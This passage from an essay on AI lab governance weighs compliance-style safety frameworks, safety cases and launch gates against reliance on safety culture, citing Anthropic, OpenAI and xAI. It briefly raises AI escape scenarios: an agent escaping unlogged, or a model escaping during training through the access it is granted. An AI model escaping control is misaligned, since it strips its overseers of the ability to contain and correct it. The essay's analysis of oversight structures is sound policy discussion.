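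These resemblances don't prove where OpenAI got its controls, and engineers trying to contain a model might have thought of most of them on their own. Safety cases are the exception, because the name and the method come from older industries, and OpenAI has compared its versions with those for aircraft and nuclear power.

### The case for the inherited structures

Compliance departments are good at assigning people to carry out a company's intentions. The best example is Karnofsky's account of how the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) led Anthropic to build its weapons filters. The case for these structures is strong for misuse by customers, where the methods inherited from compliance fit best.

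Records matter for the less familiar dangers too. Investigators can't reconstruct how an agent escaped if nobody logged its actions or wrote down who had approved its access. Outsiders can also enforce formal commitments, as California can with published frameworks and its agreement with OpenAI. A promise to have a careful culture would be much harder to enforce, which is the weak point in Robinson's preference for culture over rules.

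Inherited structures also seem to survive changes in leadership better than research teams do. OpenAI closed two of its research and advisory teams when their leaders left, but its Preparedness Framework has outlasted several heads of the team that runs it. At Anthropic, the role of Responsible Scaling Officer passed from one co-founder to another. A company can't abandon a published document as quietly as it can a team, because people notice when the document disappears.

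But a framework can survive while its contents change. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and kept the name of the policy, and xAI replaced "would" with "may". Symbolic compliance could develop this way even at a lab whose staff all mean well. Robinson's testimony adds to this concern. OpenAI had a framework, an advisory group and a safety report for each of the 12 launches he oversaw, and he still thought the company was not careful enough. He is one witness at one company, though, and he can't show how much worse things would have been without these structures.

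The best recent evidence that a launch gate can work came in the week he resigned, when OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin reported. A purely symbolic procedure would not have had a consequence that customers and competitors could see. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about six weeks later. Such a delay comes at the right time when a model's main danger is misuse by customers, but if a model might escape during training, the decision that matters comes months earlier, when somebody chooses what the model can access.
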